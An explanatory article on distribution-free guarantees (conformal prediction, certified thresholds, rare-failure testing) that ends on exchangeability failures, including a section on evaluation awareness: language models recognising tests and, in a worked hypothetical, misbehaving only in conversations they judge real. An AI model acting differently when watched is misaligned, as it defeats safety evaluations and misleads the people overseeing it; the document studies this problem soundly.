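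Their counterexample is a model that memorises its training cases and gives every unfamiliar patient its highest score. New patients get intervals from about 2/3 to 1, although the event rate is one half. The example is artificial, but the fault is an extreme form of overfitting, and flexible models often overfit. Using a separate calibration set, as in the 2015 version, makes the theorem hold again without retraining.

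### Numerical outcomes

Calibration also applies to numerical outcomes, such as the cost of an insurance claim. Predictions are expectation-calibrated if the average outcome among cases with the same prediction equals that prediction. For example, claims predicted to cost $300 must cost $300 on average. In 2024 and 2025, van der Laan and Alaa extended Venn–Abers prediction beyond yes-no events. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, describe one of the resulting methods, which gives a set that contains the outcome with a stated probability among cases with the same calibrated prediction. They note that the method needs a lot of computation and that users can only approximate the sets in practice.

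Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel construct an interval to contain a calibrated prediction, rather than the outcome itself. A yes-no event has only two labels to try, but a claim could cost any amount, and trying every amount would make the interval unbounded. They therefore try only the costs in a prediction set. This set can miss the true cost with probability α, and the resulting interval contains a calibrated prediction with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee is distribution-free and holds at every sample size for exchangeable data, provided the average cost is finite. With isotonic regression, the intervals also shrink towards zero width as the sample grows, but this result is asymptotic and needs assumptions about the structure of the data.

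As in Venn–Abers prediction, the calibrated prediction inside the interval can depend on the new case's outcome, so the interval is not a confidence interval for a group's true average. If all cases were in one group, such a confidence interval would have to contain the overall mean, and Bahadur and Savage's result rules out a useful one for unbounded costs. An insurer whose sample missed its rare, enormous claims could get a short interval far below its true average cost without violating the guarantee.

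## Guaranteed error rates for decisions, and the cost of certifying rare failures

Hospitals usually use predicted probabilities to make decisions. For example, a hospital may use a sepsis score to decide which patients can go without extra monitoring, so it needs to know how many of those patients will develop sepsis. A distribution-free method can bound that number directly, even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the hospital can check how each decision turned out and count the mistakes. The hospital needs more cases to certify a bound on rarer mistakes.

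### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into prediction sets that contain the true label with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, which needs only a trained model and a calibration set.

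For each calibration patient, the hospital computes a value s, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model put the risk of sepsis at 2%, s is 0.02 for a patient who stayed well and 0.98 for one who fell ill. The hospital sorts the n values and takes the k-th smallest as its threshold q̂, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 patients and α = 0.1, k is 90. A new patient's prediction set contains every label for which s would be at most q̂.

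The proof uses only ranks. Suppose we knew the new patient's outcome and could compute all 100 values of s. If the patients are exchangeable, the new patient's value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when this value is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99, that is, when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The probability of this is 90/100. In general it is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can only increase the coverage.

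The proof makes no assumption about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its sets will be larger. If α is less than 1/(n + 1), then k is larger than n and every set must contain every label. With 99 patients, this happens for any guarantee above 99%.

Prediction sets work well when there are many possible labels. If a photograph could show any of 1,000 kinds of object, a set of three candidates is informative. Sets are much less informative for a yes-no label. Suppose a model correctly gives every patient a 30% risk. Then s is 0.3 for the 70% who stay well and 0.7 for the 30% who fall ill, so a 90% guarantee normally needs q̂ = 0.7, and every patient gets {0, 1}. If the risk were 2%, every patient would get {0}. In both cases, the set only shows whether the risk is above or below α, which is less informative than the original score.

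Angelopoulos and Bates describe a variant that prevents the hospital from meeting its guarantee while leaving "sepsis" out of the sets for most patients who develop it. It computes a separate threshold for each label, using only the calibration patients who had that label. The sets then include "sepsis" for at least a chosen share, such as 95%, of the patients who go on to develop it. However, if 2% of 10,000 calibration patients had sepsis, only those 200 count towards the sepsis threshold. And if the model cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, the sets will also include "sepsis" for about 95% of the healthy ones.

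### One calibration set, many patients

The conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as patients. A hospital collects one calibration set, computes q̂ once and uses it for thousands of patients. If the calibration set is unrepresentative, coverage is too low for all of these patients, and treating more patients does not correct the error.

When s has no ties, the coverage for a given calibration set follows a known distribution, which Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk:

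coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, whose mean is 90%. But 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and 6% give coverage below 85%. With 1,000 patients, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. Shortfalls are then smaller but still happen about half the time.

An average over calibration sets might satisfy a regulator who oversees hundreds of hospitals, each with its own set. A single hospital needs a guarantee for the set it has:

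Pr( coverage given the calibration set ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the probability of drawing a calibration set that is too unrepresentative. Statisticians have studied prediction sets with this property, called tolerance regions, since the 1940s. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, connects this work to conformal prediction and shows that the hospital only has to choose a higher threshold. With 99 patients, it can use the 94th smallest value of s instead of the 90th. Coverage is then below 90% for only 6% of calibration sets, compared with 12% for the 93rd value. Average coverage rises to 94%, so the prediction sets are larger than the marginal guarantee requires.

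### Certifying a threshold

Suppose the hospital wants to stop monitoring patients who score below some threshold, provided that at most 1% of them develop sepsis. For each of four possible thresholds, it counts the sepsis cases among past patients who scored below it and computes an exact binomial upper limit for the true rate.

| Threshold | Patients below it | Sepsis cases | Upper limit, 90% confidence | Upper limit, 97.5% confidence |
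|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 0 | 0.57% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 900 | 3 | 0.74% | 0.97% |
| 3% | 1,400 | 10 | 1.10% | 1.31% |
| 4% | 2,600 | 17 | 0.91% | 1.04% |

Based on the 90% limits, the hospital would prefer the 4% threshold, which frees the most patients from monitoring. But each limit has up to a 10% chance of being too low, and the hospital is more likely to be misled if it picks the most convenient of four. If the true rate were just above 1% at every threshold, the probability that at least one would pass could be as high as 40%.

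*Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, treats the search as a set of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the error rate is above α, and the hospital may use the threshold only if it can reject that hypothesis. The simplest correction for testing several thresholds divides δ by their number. With δ = 0.1 and four thresholds, each limit needs 97.5% confidence, so the hospital can certify only the 1% and 2% thresholds.

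The hospital can avoid dividing δ if it fixes the order of the tests in advance, normally from the safest threshold to the riskiest, and stops at the first failure. Here, at 90% confidence, the 1% and 2% thresholds would pass and 3% would fail, so the hospital would never test 4%. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

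*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), by Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, covers the simpler case in which the error can only fall as the rule becomes more cautious. One such error is the share of all patients who are both unmonitored and septic, because raising the threshold can only add patients to that group. *Learn then Test* also handles errors without this property, such as the rate of sepsis among unmonitored patients, which may fall if a higher threshold adds mostly healthy patients.

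Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, propose a rule for flagging unreliable predictions that limits the share of all cases that are both trusted and badly wrong. With a limit of 5%, a rule that trusts only 10% of cases could be badly wrong on half of them. Barreto and colleagues therefore also offer a calibration step that, with high probability, bounds the error rate among trusted cases.

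### Routing to simpler models

Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, certify thresholds for replacing a complicated model with one that people can inspect. A logistic regression on the input alone, called the gate, determines whether a decision tree or a random forest of 1,500 trees makes the prediction. An error is a case where the tree's prediction is worse than the forest's by more than a chosen tolerance. With 90% probability, the threshold should keep the error rate among cases sent to the tree below α.

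The test used 35 datasets of 2,000 cases each, with 300 cases for calibration. The cases were settings for training machine-learning models and the target was the accuracy achieved, so the test did not involve safety-critical decisions. At α = 0.2 and the most lenient tolerance, the method sent 66% of cases to the tree, with an average error rate of 12%. This is a modest result, because sending every case to the tree would have given an error rate of 18%. With a stricter tolerance, under which sending every case to the tree would have given an error rate of 34%, the method sent 24% of cases to the tree and 15% of those were errors.

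The measured error rate exceeded α = 0.2 in 8 of 66 combinations of dataset and tolerance, or 12%, close to the permitted 10%. The share rose to 7 of 34, or 21%, at α = 0.1 and to 36% at α = 0.05. Uddin and colleagues attribute the increase to thresholds that send very few calibration cases to the tree. They also note that these counts leave out the many combinations in which no threshold passed and the method sent nothing to the tree. Those count as successes under the theorem. Out of all 210 combinations, the seven failures at α = 0.1 would be about 3%, well within the guarantee. But the theorem does not limit how often certified thresholds fail, which is what someone who has just received one wants to know.

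Uddin and colleagues also claim that their search needs no correction, but the method they cite does not justify this. Their search starts with the threshold that sends the most cases to the tree and accepts the first one that passes, which in the sepsis table would be the 4% threshold. Fixed-sequence testing, the method they cite, stops at the first failure.

Their comparison with ordinary conformal prediction is still useful. The alternative method predicts how much worse the tree will be, adds a conformal margin and uses the tree if the resulting upper limit is within the tolerance. At α = 0.2, its error rate was too high in 56% of combinations, and a more flexible regression raised this to 72%. The upper limits are valid on average over all cases, but the method uses the tree only when the limit is low, which happens disproportionately when the prediction was too optimistic. A marginal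 guarantee can therefore fail when somebody uses the intervals to select cases.

### Cruise control

A simulation in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) clearly shows the difference between an average guarantee and one for a particular calibration set. The controller limits how hard a car may accelerate, given how hard the car ahead might brake. It has 10,000 past values of the lead car's acceleration, but not the distribution they come from.

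A condition on distance and speed must hold for all of the next ten steps, each 0.01 seconds long, with probability at least 80%. This must be true for at least 85% of calibration sets. Since 0.978¹⁰ ≈ 0.8, each step may fail with probability about 2.2%.

An ordinary conformal threshold allows for braking of 1.56 m/s² on average, which the lead car exceeds in about 2.2% of steps. To get a guarantee that holds for the specific calibration set used, Lee and colleagues add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. The margin lowers the share of calibration values beyond the threshold to about 0.8% and raises the average allowance to 2.10 m/s².

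In 10,000 simulations, each with a new calibration set, the requirement held in 52.23% of runs with the ordinary threshold and 99.97% with the higher one. The first figure is about what the Beta distribution predicts, since coverage falls below its target for roughly half of all calibration sets. The second is far above the required 85%, partly because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. With the exact Beta distribution, an allowance of about 1.64 m/s² would have been enough for the same theorem. Even the allowance from Hoeffding's inequality is much less restrictive than planning for the hardest possible braking, which is 8 m/s² in this simulation.

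This was only a simulation, in which the lead car's acceleration at each step was independent of its acceleration at the step before. A real car that brakes hard is usually still braking a hundredth of a second later, and Lee and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover such dependence. Drivers would also want far more than an 80% probability of staying within the safety condition for a tenth of a second.

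### How many cases a guarantee needs

The best result a test can have is no errors at all. Suppose the hospital wants to show, with confidence 1 − δ, that its error rate is below α, and it observes n cases without an error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a system with an error rate of α or more would produce such a clean record with probability at most e^(−2nα²). Setting this to δ gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2α²).

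The exact probability of a clean record at an error rate of α is (1 − α)ⁿ, which gives

n = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

For small α this is close to ln(1/δ)/α, or about 3/α at 95% confidence.

| Error rate to rule out, 95% confidence | Clean cases needed, Hoeffding | Clean cases needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 29 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5 million | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 trillion | 3 million |

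Hoeffding's inequality is impractical for certifying a low error rate α because the number of cases it requires grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α. With the exact binomial formula, 300 cases without an error bound the rate at 1% with 95% confidence. No other method that only counts errors can do better without further assumptions, because a system with error rate α has probability (1 − α)ⁿ of making no errors in n cases, and its record is then identical to a perfect system's.

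Higher confidence requires comparatively few additional cases. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence that the error rate is below 1% raises the requirement from 299 error-free cases to 688.

A system also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it gets through 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, it fails about one time in four. The hospital can decide in advance to allow one error, but it then needs 473 cases.

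### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers ran into this problem long before they used machine learning. The usual target for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single unit.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

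Redundancy could reduce the testing needed, but only by assuming that programs fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail on one input in 100,000, and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in 10 billion. Testing each program on its own is feasible. But Butler and Finelli argue that confirming independence to the necessary precision would take as much testing as certifying the system without redundancy. Knight and Leveson had already found evidence against independence in 1986. They had students write 27 versions of the same program, ran them on a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would.

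Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar limit by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone starts with no view about the failure rate and gives every rate equal weight. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

When s = t this is one half, so a clean record of 1,000 hours gives an even chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a failure. It is very little evidence about the next billion. Stronger conclusions from the same record require a strong prior belief that the system is reliable.

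Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

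A fleet that is only about as safe as human drivers would almost certainly have some deaths over that distance, and the company would then have to estimate the death rate. Estimating it to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less severe outcomes require far fewer miles. Reported injuries occur about 70 times as often as deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet matches human drivers on injuries.

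### Adding what engineers already believe

Besides test results, engineers have evidence about an aircraft or a car from its design, from what they have proved about it and from how similar systems performed. A Bayesian can combine this evidence with a test record with no failures, but a complete prior over failure rates would include many details that nobody believes with confidence.

Conservative Bayesian methods require much less. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from an expert's confidence in a single claim and assumes the worst about everything the expert left unspecified. For example, if an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is below one in 100,000, the upper bound on the overall failure probability is still about 1%, because the method assigns the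 remaining 1% of belief to the possibility that the system always fails.

Clean operation rules out such extreme cases, so test results can make the conclusion much stronger. Suppose assessors have confidence θ that a car's fatality rate is so low that it would almost certainly have no deaths during the test. They want to conclude that the rate is at most p. In the worst case, the rest of their belief is on a rate just above p, because that is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a clean record. After n miles without a death, their confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least about

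θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

The next table applies this to Kalra and Paddock's target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Initial confidence θ that the car is nearly perfect | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 472 million |
| 50% | 270 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The argument is valid and holds at every sample size, but it is model-based. Most of the reduction in mileage comes from θ, the initial confidence. A company that starts with 90% confidence can drive a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock require, and one that starts with 95% doesn't have to drive at all. The test cannot show whether the initial confidence was justified. Assessors who start sceptical need more miles than the distribution-free calculation requires.

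### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the successes came to failing. This closeness is unusually easy to measure in language models, because a developer can compute the probability that a model gives to a particular harmful sentence even if the model never produces it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

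Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict the worst query that a model will meet after release. They call the probability p that a query leads to a given behaviour its elicitation probability, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect that for the highest scores

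log(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴, so −log p halves. The forecast is then 10⁻² for the worst query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries, and probably saw no failure, would predict that the worst of 100,000 queries in use fails one time in ten.

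Jones and colleagues tested this on four older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, were too low in 72%.

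For comparison, 1,000 queries without a failure show only that fewer than about 0.3% of queries lead to one, with 95% confidence. Any more precise estimate depends on the measured near misses and the assumption that the line continues. The forecast has no confidence level, and the 34% describes only these experiments. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have been too expensive. Most of their tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, although a model could give the same information in many other words.

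Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The tail must stay straight up to the scale of use, and the evaluation set must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. The second assumption can fail even if evaluation and use draw from the same distribution. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, an evaluation set of a million prompts has a 99% chance of including no such prompts, while 10 billion prompts in use would include about 100. The scores of ordinary prompts may give no sign of these failures, in which case no method could forecast them from those scores.

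They checked the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 when extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050.

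*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It took 309 harmful queries with 25 paraphrases each and used a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were reliable, but the test was easy. Nearly every query had some paraphrases in the 30% sample, so the remaining 70% contained almost no new kinds of request, and it was little more than twice as large as the sample.

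Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune the model so that a line fitted to a small set of inputs correctly predicts the worst scores in a larger set. In a game where a small language model must not reveal a password, this reduced the forecast's squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, and the highest probability of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. But a forecast can become accurate because the failures get worse. When they trained without a safeguard against this and always used the same split of the inputs, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

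## The i.i.d. assumption and where it fails

A distribution-free guarantee holds for any distribution P, but it still assumes that the calibration cases and the test case all come from the same P, independently or at least exchangeably, meaning that reordering the cases doesn't change their joint probability. If a hospital calibrates a model on last year's patients and this year's patients come from a different distribution, the guarantee no longer applies, no matter how many patients the calibration set contains.

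### Independent, identically distributed, exchangeable

Let Zᵢ be the i-th patient's record and outcome together. The patients are identically distributed if every Zᵢ has the same distribution P. They are independent if joint probabilities are products of separate ones,

Pr(Z₁ ∈ A₁, …, Zₙ ∈ Aₙ) = Pr(Z₁ ∈ A₁) × … × Pr(Zₙ ∈ Aₙ),

for all sets A₁ to Aₙ, so that some patients' outcomes reveal nothing about the others'. They are exchangeable if reordering them makes no difference. Formally, (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every reordering σ.

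Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than i.i.d., because exchangeable outcomes can depend on one another. Suppose two of the ten patients on a ward have sepsis, and a doctor examines all ten in random order, which amounts to drawing without replacement. Each examination has a 1 in 5 chance of finding sepsis, but if the first patient has it, the chance for the second falls to 1 in 9, so the outcomes are not independent. They are still exchangeable, because the two septic patients are equally likely to occupy any of the 45 pairs of places in the order.

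Identically distributed data are not always exchangeable. If it rains on half of all days and the weather tends to persist, every day has the same 50% chance of rain. But two wet days followed by two dry ones are more probable than four days that alternate between wet and dry, so the probability of a sequence depends on its order.

De Finetti's theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a distribution were first picked at random and every case then drawn independently from it. The theorem does not extend to every finite exchangeable sequence. On the ward, for example, finding one septic patient lowers the chance that each of the others is septic. If the patients were independent draws with a shared unknown rate of sepsis, finding one could only raise that chance or leave it unchanged.

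### Where the proofs use each assumption

Exchangeability is enough for the average guarantee of conformal prediction, because it makes the new patient's value of s equally likely to take any rank. It is also enough for Venn–Abers prediction.

Counting methods such as Clopper–Pearson intervals need independence as well. If each patient has probability p of falling ill, the formula (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ for the probability that 100 patients all stay well relies on their outcomes being independent. Hoeffding's inequality also requires independence, but it allows the patients' risks to differ. It limits how far the observed fraction who fall ill is likely to be from the average risk. Identical distribution then matters because the hospital wants to apply that average to the next patient.

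Conformal prediction also needs i.i.d. data if the hospital wants a guarantee for the particular calibration set it has. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the sample must resemble the distribution it came from, which exchangeability does not ensure. For example, if the hospital has 999 calibration patients and uses the 920th smallest value of s as its threshold, average coverage is 92%. With i.i.d. patients, coverage falls below 90% for about 1.4% of calibration sets.

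Now suppose that a clinic has 1,000 patients and puts 999 of them, chosen at random, in the calibration set. Average coverage is still 92%. But only one patient remains, and that patient's prediction set either contains the true label or doesn't, so coverage given the calibration set is zero for 8% of calibration sets. Adding a safety margin to the threshold makes these failures rarer, but coverage is still zero when they occur.

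### How deployment breaks the assumption

The simplest problem is change over time. A hospital with 200 sepsis cases among 10,000 patients gets a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 1.7% to 2.3%. If an epidemic then raises the rate to 6%, the interval no longer contains the true rate, and a larger calibration set from before the epidemic would only have made it narrower.

The guarantee can fail at a new site even if every patient's own risk stays the same. In the earlier example, half the patients who scored 2% had a 0.5% risk of sepsis and the other half had a 3.5% risk. If 90% of the patients with that score at a second hospital have the higher risk, 3.2% of all patients with that score there will develop sepsis. The score is too low for the second hospital because it was calibrated for the first hospital's mix of patients.

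Predictions can also change the outcomes. Suppose 40% of patients in the highest-risk bin develop sepsis, and the model correctly predicts 40%. Doctors then give these patients early antibiotics, which halves the rate. If the hospital recalibrates the model on the new outcomes, it will predict 20%. Doctors might then stop the treatment, and the rate would return to 40%.

Sometimes the outcome is visible only for people who received a particular decision. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same score and 10% of them would default. Loan officers interview them and approve 600, of whom 5% default. Of the other 400, 17.5% would have defaulted, but the bank never observes this. If it recalibrates on the approved loans, it will report 5% for the next applicant with that score, which is half the true figure. A hospital has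 the same problem if it tests for sepsis only when a doctor suspects it.

Adversaries choose their inputs rather than drawing them from P. Suppose a filter lets through 0.1% of ordinary spam, and a spammer tries 10,000 variants of a message on a copy of the filter. About ten will get through, and the spammer can then send only those. The filter's error rate on the messages the spammer sends is then 100%, even though 0.1% was correct for ordinary spam.

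### Clustered cases

Patients on the same ward share staff, equipment and infections, so their outcomes are often correlated. Suppose 2,900 patients come from 58 wards of 50 patients each, any two outcomes on the same ward have correlation ρ = 0.1, and outcomes on different wards are independent.

If each outcome has variance v, the total for a ward of m patients has a variance made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv each, which is mv[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The average over all n patients therefore has variance

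(v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the patients were independent, the variance would be v/n. The factor in brackets is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 2,900 patients give about as much information about the overall rate as 490 independent patients would (2,900/5.9).

The standard error is larger by a factor of √5.9, or about 2.4. For an event with a rate of 20%, an analyst who ignored the wards would report a 95% margin of 1.5 percentage points when the correct margin is 3.5. The reported interval would contain the true rate only about 58% of the time.

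Adding patients from the same wards hardly increases the effective sample size. With 500 patients per ward, the hospital would have 29,000 patients, but they would provide only as much information as about 570 independent ones. The effective sample size cannot exceed 580, which is the number of wards (58) divided by the within-ward correlation (0.1), and only adding wards can raise that limit.

A correlation of 0.1 is substantial. For an event with an average rate of 20%, the wards' rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. For a 2% event, the standard deviation would be more than twice the average rate, so a smaller correlation is more plausible. With ρ = 0.01, the 2,900 patients provide about as much information as 1,950 independent patients.

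In uniform-mass binning, the loss also depends on how each ward's patients are spread across the bins. If they are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has only five patients per ward, and the factor is 1.4 for the same correlation. If patients on the same ward have similar scores, as they might in intensive care, they fall into the same bin and the factor can be close to 5.9.

Developers can easily miss the problem. If they shuffle all 2,900 patients and split them at random, the calibration and test patients are exchangeable and come from the same wards. The test then measures how well the model works on those wards, and the error on a new ward may be much higher.

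### An audit with unseen groups

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026), a June preprint, measures how much this matters for certified thresholds. It studies detectors that accept a case if its risk score is below a threshold and otherwise abstain, for instance by leaving it to a person. The threshold is meant to keep the error rate among accepted cases within a chosen limit, with 90% confidence.

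They compared four rules for choosing the threshold. The plug-in rule takes the highest threshold at which the observed error rate is within the budget, with no allowance for chance. The other three correct for the number of thresholds tried and certify the threshold using Hoeffding's inequality, the Clopper–Pearson limit and a newer "betting" bound, respectively.

With 200 simulated i.i.d. calibration cases and a 5% budget, the plug-in rule, which has no guarantee, exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. The certified rules stayed within budget in all 2,700 runs, but partly because they accepted few cases. After the correction, Hoeffding's inequality needs at least 380 error-free cases to certify a 10% budget, so it could certify nothing at that budget with 200. Clopper–Pearson needs 73 error-free cases for the same budget. When 10% of all cases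 were errors, Clopper–Pearson accepted 55% of cases at a 10% budget but fewer than 1% at a 5% budget.

Zhou and Wang also tested scores from real detectors, which identified faulty machines by their sound or spotted AI-generated images. They split the data at random 50 times. The certified rules exceeded their budgets in 0% to 2% of splits, while the plug-in rule did so in 20% to 68% of the sound splits and 34% to 52% of the image splits.

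They then simulated six groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the score identified them. Random splits mixed all six groups in both the calibration and test sets. Grouped splits used three groups for calibration and the other three for testing. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which each rule exceeded its budget. The certified rules may do so in at most 10% of trials if the cases are exchangeable.

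| Rule and error budget | Random splits | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson, 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Clopper–Pearson, 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting bound, 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting bound, 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Plug-in, 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

Across all budgets, the Clopper–Pearson and betting rules exceeded their budget in at most 1% of trials with random splits and in 9% to 30% with unseen groups. The results at the 5% budget are compatible with the permitted failure rate of 10%, but chance does not explain the larger ones, such as the 27%, which has a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The acceptance rate did not reveal the problem either, since at the 10% budget the detector accepted 62% of cases from unseen groups and 64% with random splits.

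The evidence from real data is weaker. When Zhou and Wang left three of the seven image generators out of calibration, Clopper–Pearson exceeded a 10% budget in 2% of trials and a 20% budget in 6%, both within the permitted rate. For machine sounds, it exceeded a 40% budget in 18% to 26% of trials for three of the four scoring methods, but few users would accept a budget that high. Zhou and Wang describe the simulated groups, which differ in several ways at once, as the worst case for a single threshold.

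The failures depended on which groups were missing from calibration. At the 20% budget, Clopper–Pearson never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest image generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three. For machine sounds, nearly all failures came from valves. A 90% confidence level has little meaning for a user who monitors valves if calibration included none.

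Zhou and Wang's fix computes a separate threshold for each calibration group and uses the strictest. This reduced the failures, but at the 10% budget the share of cases that Clopper–Pearson accepted fell from 0.62 to 0.02. With three groups of 200 calibration cases, a 10% budget requires at least 83 accepted cases in every group, even if none is an error, and the hardest group rarely has that many. The fix also gives no guarantee for a group harder than any in the calibration set.

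### Language models that recognise tests

Developers estimate how often a language model misbehaves by giving it test prompts, and use the result to predict its behaviour after release. A statistical guarantee for this prediction would require the test conversations to be exchangeable with real ones. Many models can tell the two apart better than chance, which would be impossible if they were exchangeable.

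This ability, known as evaluation awareness, matters most if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of conversations it classifies as real and in none it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests but mistakes 30% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in 0.2% of tests and 1.4% of real conversations. As calculated earlier, 299 tests without a failure should show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A model that failed 1.4% of tests would pass all 299 only 1.5% of the time, but this one passes them all 55% of the time. More tests of the same kind would only estimate the 0.2% more precisely.

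In a training run that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. More recent results are higher, though they measure different things. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one between 76% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 89% of the time (Claude Opus 4.6), where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest, so the models that have since replaced them may well do better.

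Part of this ability comes from differences in content, because the test transcripts include many short questions and the real ones include many coding sessions. These differences also violate exchangeability. One way to make tests more realistic is to take real conversations, delete the last reply and have the new model write it. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies. That model's identity explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like a conversation looked, even after they had regenerated the last nine messages.

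A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six openly available models could be used to distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. Counting answers that mention a test can therefore greatly underestimate how often a model recognises one. Heidari and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

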